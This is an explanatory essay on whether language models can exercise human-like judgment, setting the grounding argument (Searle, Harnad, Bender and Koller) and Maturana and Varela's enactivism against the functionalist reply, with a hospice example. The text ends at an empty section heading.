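# Whether language models can model human judgment without living a human life: the grounding argument, enactivism and the functionalist reply

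## What the question asks

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people now ask them questions they would once have asked a doctor, a lawyer or a friend. Many of these questions, such as whether to report a colleague or move a parent into a home, can't be looked up and take judgment to answer. People have living bodies, have felt pain and pleasure, care how things turn out, and have to answer for what they decide. A language model has no such history and is trained mostly on what people have written. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree over whether that training is enough for a model to exercise judgment, or only enough for it to write as people do when they judge.

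### How developers make a language model

Text prediction comes first. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network has to supply the next one. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "the cat sat on the", where the right continuation is "mat". The exercise sounds trivial but takes in a great deal. To continue a question about the capital of France, the network has to produce "Paris"; to continue a request for the French for "sea otter", it has to produce "loutre de mer". For any stretch of text the network returns a probability for each token that might follow, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. For a text of three tokens:

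P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The bar means "given". When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts the next one.

This stage takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Nobody tells the network what a word means. It develops internal representations in which words from similar contexts lie close together. A word's representation also depends on the words around it, so "play" has a different representation in "the children play" than in "theatrical play".

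Developers then train the network further by giving it good answers to imitate and rewarding the kinds of output that human raters prefer. Schüle holds that this mainly controls the output and leaves the model's handling of word meanings much as it was. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that training on the ratings changes the same weights that carry the model's knowledge and skills, so it does not add a removable filter over a neutral core. The two views are largely compatible, since Schüle is writing about the meaning of words and sentences and Lin about behaviour. Behaviour matters more for judgment, and a current model's behaviour is learned from people's ratings of its answers as well as from their books.

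Developers also train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and training rewards it if the answer is correct or the program works. Models with this training write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. They therefore learn from results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program crashes, and no longer only from human prose. This contact with the world is narrow, though. Lin notes that search guided by an automatic evaluator works best where explicit criteria exist and less well where people contest them, and people contest most of the criteria for advising a family.

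The public uses a larger system with a model inside it. The system can take in images and sound, search the web, run programs and operate a computer. It feeds the results back into the model's input, so predicting the next token becomes a way of choosing the next action. Access to tools can make a large difference. In one of Lin's examples, a model with access to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

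Lin distinguishes several forms of memory in these systems. The weights hold a compressed and imperfect record of the training data, and they stay fixed while people use the system. The current input holds the conversation so far. Separate files hold notes, user profiles and documents, which the product can add to the input later. A conversation therefore does not change the model the way a hard night on the ward might change a nurse. Anything from the conversation lasts only if the product stores a record of it or the developer later trains on it.

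By late 2026 language models can do a great deal of expert work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page on one of the strongest public models, describes engineering projects that the model runs for days while directing hundreds of subordinate agents. It reports scores of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, and 64.9% on a simulated robotics test where the previous version scored 27.6%. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), says that the model and its less restricted counterpart solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Nine months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had listed independent multi-day projects among the things most experts agreed AI could not do.

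Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the model nearly matches most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. The remaining gaps are partly in taste and judgment. Mollick asked the model for an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first attempt was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each fault in minutes but had detected none of them itself. Mollick is not sure whether this was a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or a failure to specify the request, a doubt that would not arise over a faulty proof.

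### What judgment is

Judgment is deciding what to think or do in a particular case by weighing what matters in it, when no rule settles the answer. A hospice nurse uses judgment to decide whether a patient would do better today awake and in some pain or comfortable and mostly asleep. Converting a dose of one painkiller into the equivalent dose of another is calculation, because anyone who follows the procedure correctly gets the same answer. Knowing that a certain drug often causes nausea is recall. The nurse needs the calculation and the recall, but they don't settle the decision, and two good nurses may choose differently without either being mistaken.

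Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, break the moral form of this skill into five parts: identifying the features of a case that matter, deciding how much each one weighs, saying what reasons they supply, combining them into a verdict, and recognising when information is missing. They object that existing tests rely too heavily on ready-made cases with the morally important features already highlighted, and mainly assess the verdict. In a hospice, nobody highlights these features, and much of the skill lies in noticing them, for instance that a patient goes quiet whenever a relative speaks for him.

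Some definitions of judgment rule machines out from the start. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. In the Social Science Research Council's summary, deciding is a computational activity that a programmer could in principle write down, while choosing is the product of judgment, which can take in emotions and other factors outside mathematics. If computation can never amount to judgment, then a language model cannot judge, whatever the evidence about its performance. The definition in terms of cases and weighing is more useful because it leaves open what does the weighing. A network's arithmetic is calculation at one level of description, just as a nurse's thinking is chemistry at one level, but we can't tell from either description whether the problem had a rule to settle it.

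### Three claims that people run together

The most modest claim is that a model can predict what people would judge, as a good pollster can. The prediction may be accurate even when the judgment is poor. For example, if the nurses at a hospice defer too readily to the loudest relative, a model that predicts their advice perfectly will predict bad advice.

A bolder claim is that a model can make good judgments itself. To do so, it must give advice that is right, or at least defensible, and that remains so as the details change. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a paper about testing for this. In UAB Reporter (2026), the university's news service, he distinguished moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the considerations that matter.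 For example, whether a lie is wrong depends partly on whether it protects a surprise party but not on the day it is told, so a competent adviser should take account of the party and ignore the day. The paper, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Haas and colleagues, 2026), describes the "facsimile problem" as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments beneath it. Researchers can test for this by changing the wording and facts of a case and comparing the answers, so whether models can make good judgments remains an empirical question. In April 2026, May thought that current systems lacked moral competence but that future ones might have it.

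Another claim is that a model can be a judge, meaning someone who cares about the outcome and answers for it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that current models lack moral competence in a strong sense that requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Being a judge is different from being very good at issuing judgments. A tired and prejudiced nurse who gives terrible advice is still a judge, because the family can demand reasons from her, blame her and receive her apology. Lin recalls a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer. The tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility.

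Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using evidence for one claim to support another. Close agreement with human ratings supports the claim that language models can predict human judgments and, if the raters are wise, gives some support to the claim that they can make good ones. It has no bearing on whether the models care. Proof that they feel nothing would refute the claim that they can be judges in the full sense, but it would count against their advice only if good judgment requires feeling, and much of the disagreement is about whether it does.

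### The daughter's question

A man dying in a hospice is on a treatment that may give him a few more weeks but makes him sick. His daughter asks a nurse whether he should continue it.

Suppose that she also asks a language model the question and gives it everything she knows. The answer includes questions about what her father has said about the time he has left, and whether anyone has asked him directly. It covers what can ease the sickness and what probably cannot. It suggests asking the doctors about a short break from the treatment, with a date to revisit the decision, and explains that stopping would not mean abandoning him. Experienced nurses read the answer and find it excellent. This is plausible, since May mentions studies in which many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the *New York Times* ethics column.

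Perhaps nothing is missing when the advice comes from the model, since the daughter needed good advice and got it. But the nurse has been sick herself, has sat with many people in their last weeks, and will see the daughter again on Thursday. If the advice turns out badly, it will trouble her, and the daughter can tell her so to her face. None of this is true of the model. The example grants that the model's answer is as good as a fine nurse's, so anyone who thinks the nurse's history matters can argue either that it affects the quality of advice in cases the admiring nurses did not see, or that it matters for some reason other than the quality of advice.

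People have taken three positions on this choice. According to the grounding argument, words learned only from other words never connect with what they are about, so the model can use the vocabulary of sickness and dying but doesn't grasp what either is. Enactivism, which began with the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, treats cognition as the activity of a living body dealing with its surroundings. Enactivists conclude that a system with no life to sustain has no basis for judgment. On the functional-competence view, judgment is the ability to respond well across a wide range of cases, so anything with that ability can judge.

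Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make a sweeping case against the models that combines grounding, experience and stakes. They divide human judgment into seven stages, from perception to the final verdict, and argue that people and models differ at every one. They describe a person's judgment as a commitment, where a mistake can mean losing a relationship or a livelihood, and a model's as only a distribution over next tokens. Some of their objections concern what models can do, and these can be tested against evidence. For example, their claim that models have no means of monitoring their own errors is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of Fable 5.2, which tests its own work and flags results that do not reproduce. Their central objection does not depend on how well models score on tests. They hold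 that the problem persists even when the outputs are accurate, because the user receives a conclusion that no process of evaluation has produced.

The positions differ on four questions. The first is how much can be learned from text. Countless people have described nausea in writing, but it is unclear how much of the experience their descriptions convey. The second is how well models perform, especially on cases unlike those in their training. Defenders of functional competence expect the answer to nearly settle the dispute, while enactivists expect it to settle little. The third is whether caring is part of judging or merely accompanies it in creatures like us. The fourth is whether a body would help, which divides the models' critics. If the problem is a missing connection between words and things, cameras and a mechanical arm might supply it. If the problem is that the system has nothing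 to lose, they would not help, because a robot that can sit for a year with a flat battery and restart unharmed would be no better placed than a chatbot to advise the daughter.

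## The grounding argument

The grounding argument begins with how language models learn. A child sees dogs, strokes them and hears people call them "dogs". A model only finds the word "dog" near other words, such as "pet" and "bark". As an argument against machine judgment, the grounding argument has four premises:

1. A language model has learned only how words relate to other words.
2. The relations among words do not determine what any of the words are about.
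3. The people who wrote the text cannot supply the missing connection on the model's behalf.
4. To judge a case, one has to grasp what the words that describe it are about.

If all four are true, a language model cannot judge whether the dying man in the hospice should continue his treatment, even if its answer sounds wise.

Each premise has opponents. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that current models learn more than how words relate, because developers also train them to give accurate answers. They also argue, more cautiously, that relations among words can sometimes be enough. Other philosophers think writers can pass the connection on to a model, much as teachers enable pupils to talk about Napoleon without having met him. Defenders of functional competence reject the last premise, at least if "grasp" means anything beyond handling the words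 well in every case.

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined following a computer program by hand. He sits in a room, and people outside pass in messages in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but he follows the program's rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. The replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, yet Searle understands none of the messages. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, argues that this should count against computers too, because a program is the same program whatever runs it. If running it were enough to understand Chinese, Searle would understand Chinese.

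The best-known reply is that Searle is only one component, like a neuron in a brain, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not know what the characters meant. The thought experiment relies on what he would notice about himself and does not identify what he lacks.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that Searle's symbols lack a connection to things. He called the question of how symbols could get that connection the symbol grounding problem, and illustrated it with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Travis, in *Could a Language Model Know What a Dog Is?*, separates two versions of this example. A reader who already speaks some language would find it difficult to learn Chinese from the dictionary, but could try to link the new words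 to familiar ones. For a reader with no language, it looks impossible, because each entry leads only to more entries. A language model begins its training with no language, so it is in the second reader's position.

### A dictionary of six words

A very small dictionary makes the difficulty easier to see:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| pain | bad, not comfort |
| comfort | good, not pain |
| sick | in pain, not well |
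| well | in comfort, not sick |
| bad | as the sick are, not good |
| good | as the well are, not bad |

Someone who knew none of these words could learn a fair amount from the entries, for instance that pain and comfort exclude each other and that pain goes with being sick. But another community could use the same six words with the meanings in each pair swapped, calling comfort "pain" and pain "comfort", healthy people "sick" and sick people "well", and good things "bad" and bad things "good". Its dictionary would match the first one entry for entry. It too would define "pain" as "bad, not comfort", because in that community "pain" means comfort, "bad" means good and "comfort" means pain.

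The words relate to one another in the same way in both communities, but each word refers to something different. A reader with only the dictionary can't tell which community wrote it. If the next page advised doctors to stop a treatment when the patient is in pain, the reader would not know whether that meant stopping when the patient suffers or when the patient is at ease.

Real English is less symmetrical. People take pills to relieve pain but not to relieve comfort, and every such fact rules out the simple swap. A defender of the argument can answer that "pills" and "take" are also words, so a more thorough relabelling could reassign them. The example therefore proves that relations among words can leave open what the words are about, but not that billions of sentences leave open any alternative that a sensible reader would take seriously.

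One link to something outside the dictionary is enough to rule out the swap. A reader who has hurt a knee while someone said "pain" knows which community wrote the entries. Learning all six words by looking them up takes more than one such link. A reader who already knows "pain", "well" and "bad" can work out "sick" and "good", and then "comfort". A reader who starts with "pain", "sick" and "bad" gets stuck, because "comfort" is defined using "good", "good" using "well", and "well" using "comfort".

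### How many words need a connection to the world

Harnad's group has asked the same question about real dictionaries. It treats a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009) illustrates the method's first step with an invented dictionary. The researchers removed "apple", "banana" and "tomato", which define no other words. "Fruit", "red" and "yellow" then had nothing left to define, so the researchers removed them too, followed by "color" and "edible". The six remaining words were "bad", "dark", "good", "light", "no" and "not". The group calls such a remainder the kernel, and its words can define every other word in the dictionary.

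A kernel still contains more words than a reader needs to know at the start. The next step is to find the smallest set of words that breaks every circle of definitions. A reader who knows those words can learn all the others by looking them up in the right order. In the invented dictionary, three words are enough, one from each of the pairs bad/good, dark/light and no/not.

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, applied the method to four English dictionaries. Two of them, learners' dictionaries from Cambridge and Longman, were supposed to define every word from a controlled vocabulary of about 2,000. Neither did, so the researchers worked out genuine defining vocabularies from the networks. The kernels came to roughly a tenth of each dictionary, and the smallest sets had only 373 words for Cambridge and 452 for Longman. For the much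 larger Merriam-Webster and WordNet, several days of computing produced nearly minimal sets of 1,396 and 1,094 words. Each dictionary has a vast number of such sets, so no particular thousand words are the foundation of English.

These figures rest on simplifications. The researchers used only the first meaning of each word and treated a definition as an unordered list of words, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would count as the same. They also noted that definitions can't convey a new sensation, so a person has to smell something acetic to learn how it smells.

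People tend to learn kernel words young and use them often, which fits the idea that experience comes before definitions. But *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) reports that kernel words were more abstract than the rest once the researchers allowed for the age at which people learn each word, so they are not simply names for things a parent can point at. Harnad warns against concluding that a child needs only a thousand grounded words. Lexicographers write dictionaries for adults, and children learn to sort many kinds of things before they can name any of them.

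Harnad holds that a person grounds their first words by learning to do the right thing with the right kind of thing. His example is a castaway on an island where only mushrooms grow, some of them poisonous. The castaway learns which features mark the safe ones by trial and error, sometimes getting sick. Harnad calls this direct grounding. Once a person has grounded enough words this way, they can learn others from descriptions, which he calls indirect grounding. A friend who knows the island could, for example, explain which features to look for, but the explanation works only if the castaway already knows what words such as "spotted" and "bitter" refer to.

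Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, argues that language models have neither kind of grounding, because descriptions can't help a system that has no grounded words to start from. He was responding to Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who also think that models lack grounding. Harnad prefers to call what models do cheating, because they pass a conversational test using crib notes on a superhuman scale, written by people whose words are grounded.

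Harnad still allows models a useful role. The words in an explanation must be grounded for the learner, but they need not be grounded for the source, which may be a textbook or a language model. The dying man's daughter knows what sickness and tiredness are, so she can understand and act on a model's explanation of what a short break from treatment might involve, even if Harnad is right that the explanation means nothing to the model. His version of the argument therefore gives her a reason to treat the model like a very good book and make the judgment herself, but no reason to discard its advice.

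### The octopus and the coconut catapult

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the castaways write about, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it seems to mean nothing by them.

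In Searle's thought experiment, a programmer supplies the rules, whereas the octopus works out its own from the statistics of what it overhears. The octopus story therefore extends the argument from programmed systems to trained ones. Bender and Koller also define meaning partly by what a speaker intends to communicate, which raises a separate objection. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that critics often conflate the two. A system could have words connected to coconuts and still not intend to tell anyone anything, so grounding would at most partly answer the objection about intentions. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* develops that objection. It argues that most expressions have several possible interpretations and that only a speaker's intentions can select one, so a system without intentions produces words that mean nothing.

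Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away eventually. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would fail, because it had never encountered coconuts, rope or anything else it would need to think about. Language models now answer that kind of question readily. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this as a challenge to the prediction, and in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch.

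Bender and Koller can fairly reply that their octopus might still fail, because it listened to only two people. But a language model has read physics textbooks and the accounts of people who built catapults, so the octopus's failure would not show what language models can't do.

Critics had predicted that a system without grounding would go wrong as soon as a question concerned real objects in a new arrangement. Because that prediction failed, they no longer have a practical test and have to rely on the intuition that the octopus's signals mean nothing to it, however good they are. No conversation could confirm or refute that intuition. Harnad openly accepts this position. He admits that GPT-4's abilities surprised him and that nobody understands how it does so well, but he denies that it understands anything. Since no performance in conversation could refute his argument, he can't use it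 to show that a model's advice will be worse than a nurse's.

Catapults are also an easy case because anyone can see whether the coconut flies, whereas the daughter has no comparable way to check the advice about her father. If a model trained on text succeeds with catapults, it can deal with objects it has never touched, but we still wouldn't know how well it can weigh a few more weeks of life against feeling sick.

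### From symbols to vectors

Searle and Harnad were writing about programs that handle separate symbols by explicit rules. A language model's internal representations are vectors, long lists of numbers whose arrangement reflects how people use words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that vectors face a version of the same difficulty, which they call the vector grounding problem. They ask how a list of numbers can refer to a dog, rather than only relate to other lists, without a person to interpret it.

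The words on a photocopy mean what their author meant, so the grounding problem does not arise for a photocopier. But most of the sentences a language model writes are new, so no single author's meaning carries over to them.

People use "grounding" for several things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects, in the case of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Referential | the word or internal state with actual dogs |
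| Sensorimotor | the word with the look or sound of a dog, or with movements such as stroking one |
| Relational | the word with other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | one speaker's use of the word with another's, so that both mean the same by it |
| Epistemic | the word with stored information about dogs, as in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. A database consists of more representations, and someone would still have to explain what those are about. Likewise, if two speakers agree on how to use a word, someone would still have to explain what the word is about.

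Their most surprising claim is that sensorimotor grounding has this fault too. They discuss CLIP, a system that turns pictures and captions into vectors and learns to bring the vectors of matching pairs together. When a picture of a dog is matched with its caption, both vectors are inside the system, and the link between them does not explain what makes either one about a dog. If the picture's resemblance to a dog is what connects the system to the world, the link between the vectors adds nothing to that connection.

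In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad replies that Coelho Mollo and Millière have misread him. He agrees that the problem concerns the connection between words and their referents, but by direct grounding he means being able to recognise and handle the thing itself, such as an apple. A stored image of an apple is not enough. This is a good reply, because a castaway who can pick out the safe mushrooms has done more than match pictures to labels. The published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper seems to take this into account. According to Rhee's summary in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), sensorimotor grounding there also covers direct contact between sensors and the world, and they still deny that reference requires it.

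The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, since both explain reference by a history of getting things right and wrong. But Harnad requires the corrections to come from the learner's own dealings with the world, while Coelho Mollo and Millière allow others to correct the learner.

### How training on feedback could supply reference

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must "stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world", as smoke does to fire, and it must have "a history of selection" that gave it the function of carrying that information. The second condition is there because many things carry information without having the function of doing so. Smoke has no such function, so it can't malfunction. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because they exist today as a result of earlier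 hearts keeping animals alive that way. Similarly, some cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent what is there when an illusion makes them fire.

Suppose one of the dying man's drugs often causes nausea. Patients complain of it, doctors write it down, and some of this writing ends up in a model's training data. After training, some of the model's internal states become active when a text concerns drugs of this kind. These states carry information about the drugs that came from the people who took them. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not find such an indirect route suspicious, because most people who can talk about enriched uranium have never been near any.

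Developers then train the model on feedback. They ask it about the drug's side effects, and raters who care about accuracy prefer the true answer to the false one. Training makes answers like the preferred one more probable, which strengthens the internal states that helped produce it. The states last because they carried correct information about the drug, so carrying that information is now their function. If they later contribute to a false answer about a drug, they have failed at their function, and the standard is how the drug affects people. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, this is enough for the states to refer to the drug and for the model's words about it to have a meaning of their own. Even a model that often invents side effects can refer to the drug.

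Training on text alone may sometimes produce the same result, though the evidence for this is more tentative. Researchers trained a small model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and it developed internal states that tracked which player held each square. When the researchers altered one of these states, as if a piece now belonged to the other player, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. A system trained only on symbols had come to represent what the symbols described. Othello has a small board and strict rules, so the result may not extend far.

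The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that so small a part of training should determine whether a model's words mean anything, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, since a simple animal can have states about its surroundings and a complicated machine may have none. They accept the strange consequence that if an untrained model happened to have exactly the same weights as a trained one, its words would refer to nothing, even though it would give the daughter the same advice, word for word.

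A more practical weakness is that raters seldom compare an answer with the drug itself. They compare it with what they believe or can look up, so training favours any mistake they share. In such cases the model's internal states might have the function of tracking what raters approve of. Training on tasks that a computer can check avoids this problem. It remains when models are trained on advice about the dying man, because no reference book contains the right answer and raters can reward only what strikes them as thoughtful. The feedback argument makes a good case that a model's words can be about the facts of his illness, but a much weaker one about how much those facts should matter to his decision.

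### Reference by inheritance

Another reply does not depend on feedback. Rhee traces it to Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that the strings of text in a model's training data are more than shapes because they have a history of use among people who were talking about things. The name "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers leads back to the man, and a speaker can join the chain without having met him or knowing much about him. Koch argues that models can join it too, at least for names and certain similar terms. If this is right, the swapped dictionary is not a problem, because the six words already mean what the community that wrote them meant, even if a reader cannot work out which community that was.

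The inheritance view explains why a model's words might count as being about pain, but not how their connection to pain affects what the model does. Rhee, a physicist, tries to explain this. He thinks philosophers have relied too heavily on the picture of a word hooking onto an object, a connection nobody can inspect in another person. We judge whether someone is talking about Paris by whether they can answer questions about it, tell it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. Rhee calls the whole pattern of descriptions, memories, feelings, uses and corrections behind a word its referential profile.

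People build these profiles partly from perception and their own past, and a model has neither. But people's dealings with the world leave patterns in language, and training turns these patterns into stable numerical relations among the model's weights and internal states. As evidence, Rhee cites research that found internal features corresponding to particular places, facts and emotions, some of which affect the output when researchers alter them. He concludes that models may refer to things in a derivative way that depends on language, but that they do not refer as people do.

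The profile account suits judgment better than the hook does, because it allows for degrees. A nurse's profile for "nausea" might include what she has read, the patients she has nursed and her own seasickness on a ferry. A model's profile contains only text, though far more of it than she has read. Whether this limits what the model can do depends on how much of the other experience people have put into words.

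Some critics would reject all these replies. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, holds that organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them, and that simple creatures do this without representations. On this view, which has much in common with enactivism, a theory of grounding should not start by asking how vectors come to refer.

### What reference leaves open

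A person who has never felt pain can still use the word to refer to it. Imagine a doctor who was born unable to feel pain. She can ask patients where it hurts, understand their answers and prescribe the right drug, and when she writes "pain" in the notes, she means what her colleagues mean. People blind from birth talk about colours in much the same way. But the doctor has a lifetime of other sensations to build on, as Harnad insists blind people do, and a language model has none, so her case shows only that referring to a feeling does not require having felt it.

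In their 2026 summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière repeat that a system can have internal states about the world without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Cells that detect edges, for example, do not understand edges. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) asks what referential grounding then achieves. If it is not evidence of understanding, its main use is to explain why models succeed, and they might have succeeded just as well without it. He suspects that understanding would then have to involve some awareness that one understands. Searle held this view, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected it because people often understand things without being conscious that they do.

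Harnad treats the feeling of understanding as separate from the grounding problem. He thinks it feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat, that models lack this feeling, and that nobody can explain why a robot with all the right abilities would need it. So even a complete solution to the grounding problem would leave the daughter's question partly unanswered. A model's word "nausea" may refer to the same thing as the nurse's and the father's. But the nurse also knows what it is like to be unable to face food, and this may help her see how hard another month of nausea would be for him.

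## The enactive theory of cognition

The grounding argument concerns how words connect with things. Enactivists start with organisms that have no words, because they hold that even a single cell has a simple form of cognition. The theory's founders, the biologists Maturana and Varela, worked together in Santiago, Chile, in the early 1970s. Both had come to doubt that a mind takes in information from the world and processes it.

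In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana (1970) set out to study knowing as a biologist studies any other activity of organisms. He thought biologists too easily forget their own part in the study. "Anything said is said by an observer," he wrote, and an observer sees more than the organism does. A biologist at a microscope sees a bacterium, the drop of water around it and the edge of the slide. The bacterium deals only with what can affect it, which Maturana called its niche. When the biologist says that the bacterium has information about its environment, the biologist is describing a relation that only an observer can see.

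### What makes a thing alive

Maturana distinguished a thing's organization from its structure. The organization is the set of relations that makes it the kind of thing it is, while the structure is the parts and relations it has at the moment. New tyres and a bent wheel change a bicycle's structure, but it is still a bicycle. Melting it down would destroy its organization.

Structure also determines how a thing reacts. The same push rolls a ball, breaks a vase and startles a cat because they are built differently. Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, concluded that a system's surroundings can trigger a change in it but can't determine what the change will be. He called the trigger a perturbation if the system keeps its organization. He had already applied this idea to teaching in 1970, arguing that knowledge does not pass from speaker to listener, because listeners have to create it themselves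 and can do so only if they are ready to.

In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) describe living things as systems that produce themselves, and they call this self-production autopoiesis. A cell is a network of chemical reactions that produce the molecules needed to carry on the same reactions. They also produce the molecules of a membrane, which keeps everything close enough together for the reactions to continue. The parts of an autopoietic system must keep regenerating the network that produces them and set it apart from its surroundings as a distinct unit. A car factory is not autopoietic because it produces cars and was itself built by other companies.

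Reproduction is not part of the definition. A mule is alive although it is usually sterile, and a cell has to exist before it can divide.

### A cell on a grid

To show autopoiesis at work in something simpler than a cell, the 1974 paper describes a computer simulation. Its world is a flat grid of squares. Most squares hold a particle of substrate, the raw material, and one or a few hold a catalyst. Three reactions can take place:

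| Reaction | What happens |
|---|---|
| Composition | A catalyst turns two neighbouring substrate particles into one link |
| Concatenation | Links bond to one another and form an unbranched chain |
| Disintegration | A link, free or bonded, breaks down into substrate |

At each step, the free particles move at random, and a catalyst makes at most one link by combining two particles into one. This leaves an empty square that substrate can drift into. Links that meet may bond if the chain does not bend too sharply. Eventually, a chain may close on itself with a catalyst inside.

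Substrate, the raw material for links, can pass through the wall of bonded links, but catalysts and free links cannot. The catalyst therefore keeps turning incoming substrate into new links, which stay inside. When a link in the wall decays, it leaves a gap. Because the wall has kept free links nearby, one may reach the gap before the catalyst drifts out and bond with the neighbouring links, closing the wall again.

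This works only within limits. The smallest closed wall with any space inside has about ten links, and if each link has much more than a one in a hundred chance of decaying at each step, no enclosure lasts. Larger walls have more links to lose, so decay also limits their size. Stopping the program while the wall is whole would leave a pattern of particles that looks the same. The paper compares this pattern to a crystal, because it has the right shape but no longer produces anything.

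When McMullin and Varela rebuilt the program in the 1990s, they found that the published rules were incomplete. The missing rule, which they recovered from unpublished code for an early version, keeps free links near a chain from bonding with each other, so that they remain available for repairs. The simulation also falls short of a cell in a more basic way, because a real cell makes its own enzymes, while nothing inside the simulated wall produces the catalyst. The 1974 definition allows for this by admitting permanent parts that are needed to produce other parts.

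Maturana defined a living system in 1978 as an autopoietic system in physical space. The simulated wall encloses only squares on a grid, so we need not conclude that the program is alive.

### To live is to know

An autopoietic system takes in matter and energy, but its processes form a loop in which each depends on others in the same network. Enactivists call this operational closure. Maturana thought that the nervous system is also closed, since activity in nerve cells leads only to more activity in nerve cells. An animal's movements change what it senses, but on his view the loop is still closed because the outside world is part of it.

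Maturana compared an animal's nervous system to a pilot who lands in zero visibility by keeping the instrument readings within set limits. When friends on the ground congratulate him on a wonderful flight, the pilot replies that he did not fly and only kept some dials where they should be. Flight and landing belong to the friends' description, and Maturana held that the nervous system is always in the pilot's position.

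Such a closed system can still come to fit its surroundings, as a shoe and a foot come to fit each other after months of walking. The surroundings trigger changes in the system, but its own structure determines what those changes are, and changes that would destroy it do not persist. Maturana called this fit structural coupling. It develops over generations as species evolve, and over a lifetime as an individual learns.

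From these ideas he derived his best-known claim, that "to live is to cognite". He argued that what an observer calls cognition is effective behaviour in some setting. A living system must act in ways that keep its autopoiesis going, or it dies, so effective behaviour is the continuation of autopoiesis in that setting. On this view, plants and bacteria have cognition too. A nervous system does not create cognition, but it greatly enlarges what an organism can respond to. Light striking a cat's eye causes chemical events in single cells, but the cat responds to a relation among thousands of these events, which an observer calls a bird.

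The derivation supports the claim that an organism's cognition depends on its life, but it does not establish that the two are the same thing. An organism must stay alive in order to act, yet not everything it does well is part of staying alive. For example, a nurse who solves a crossword has behaved effectively, though her cells would have done just as well if she hadn't solved it.

### Languaging

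Maturana applied the same approach to language. Suppose two animals that can learn live side by side, and each triggers changes in the other until their behaviour fits together. Maturana called this fitted behaviour a consensual domain, and an observer might say that one animal signals and the other understands. Language begins when the animals also coordinate how they coordinate. For example, two nurses who have worked together for years may need only a glance to lift a patient together. If one says afterwards, "When I nod, wait a second," she is using one act of coordination to adjust another.

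In later writings Maturana called this activity "languaging", using a verb because he regarded it as something people do together. In his view, they transmit nothing to each other. He saw a description as behaviour that fits into a shared practice, and wrote that it is "constitutively not a description of anything". Meaning and reference, he thought, come up only when observers discuss that practice.

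If Maturana was right, the disputes over how words or vectors refer to things start from a mistaken picture of language. His definition of a consensual domain excludes language models, because such a domain arises between organisms, through changes in both of them over their lives. A model does take part in some of the interaction he described, since its sentences trigger changes in readers and their replies change what it writes next. But its weights stay fixed while people talk to it, so in an ordinary conversation only the person changes in the lasting way he had in mind.

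### From biology to experience

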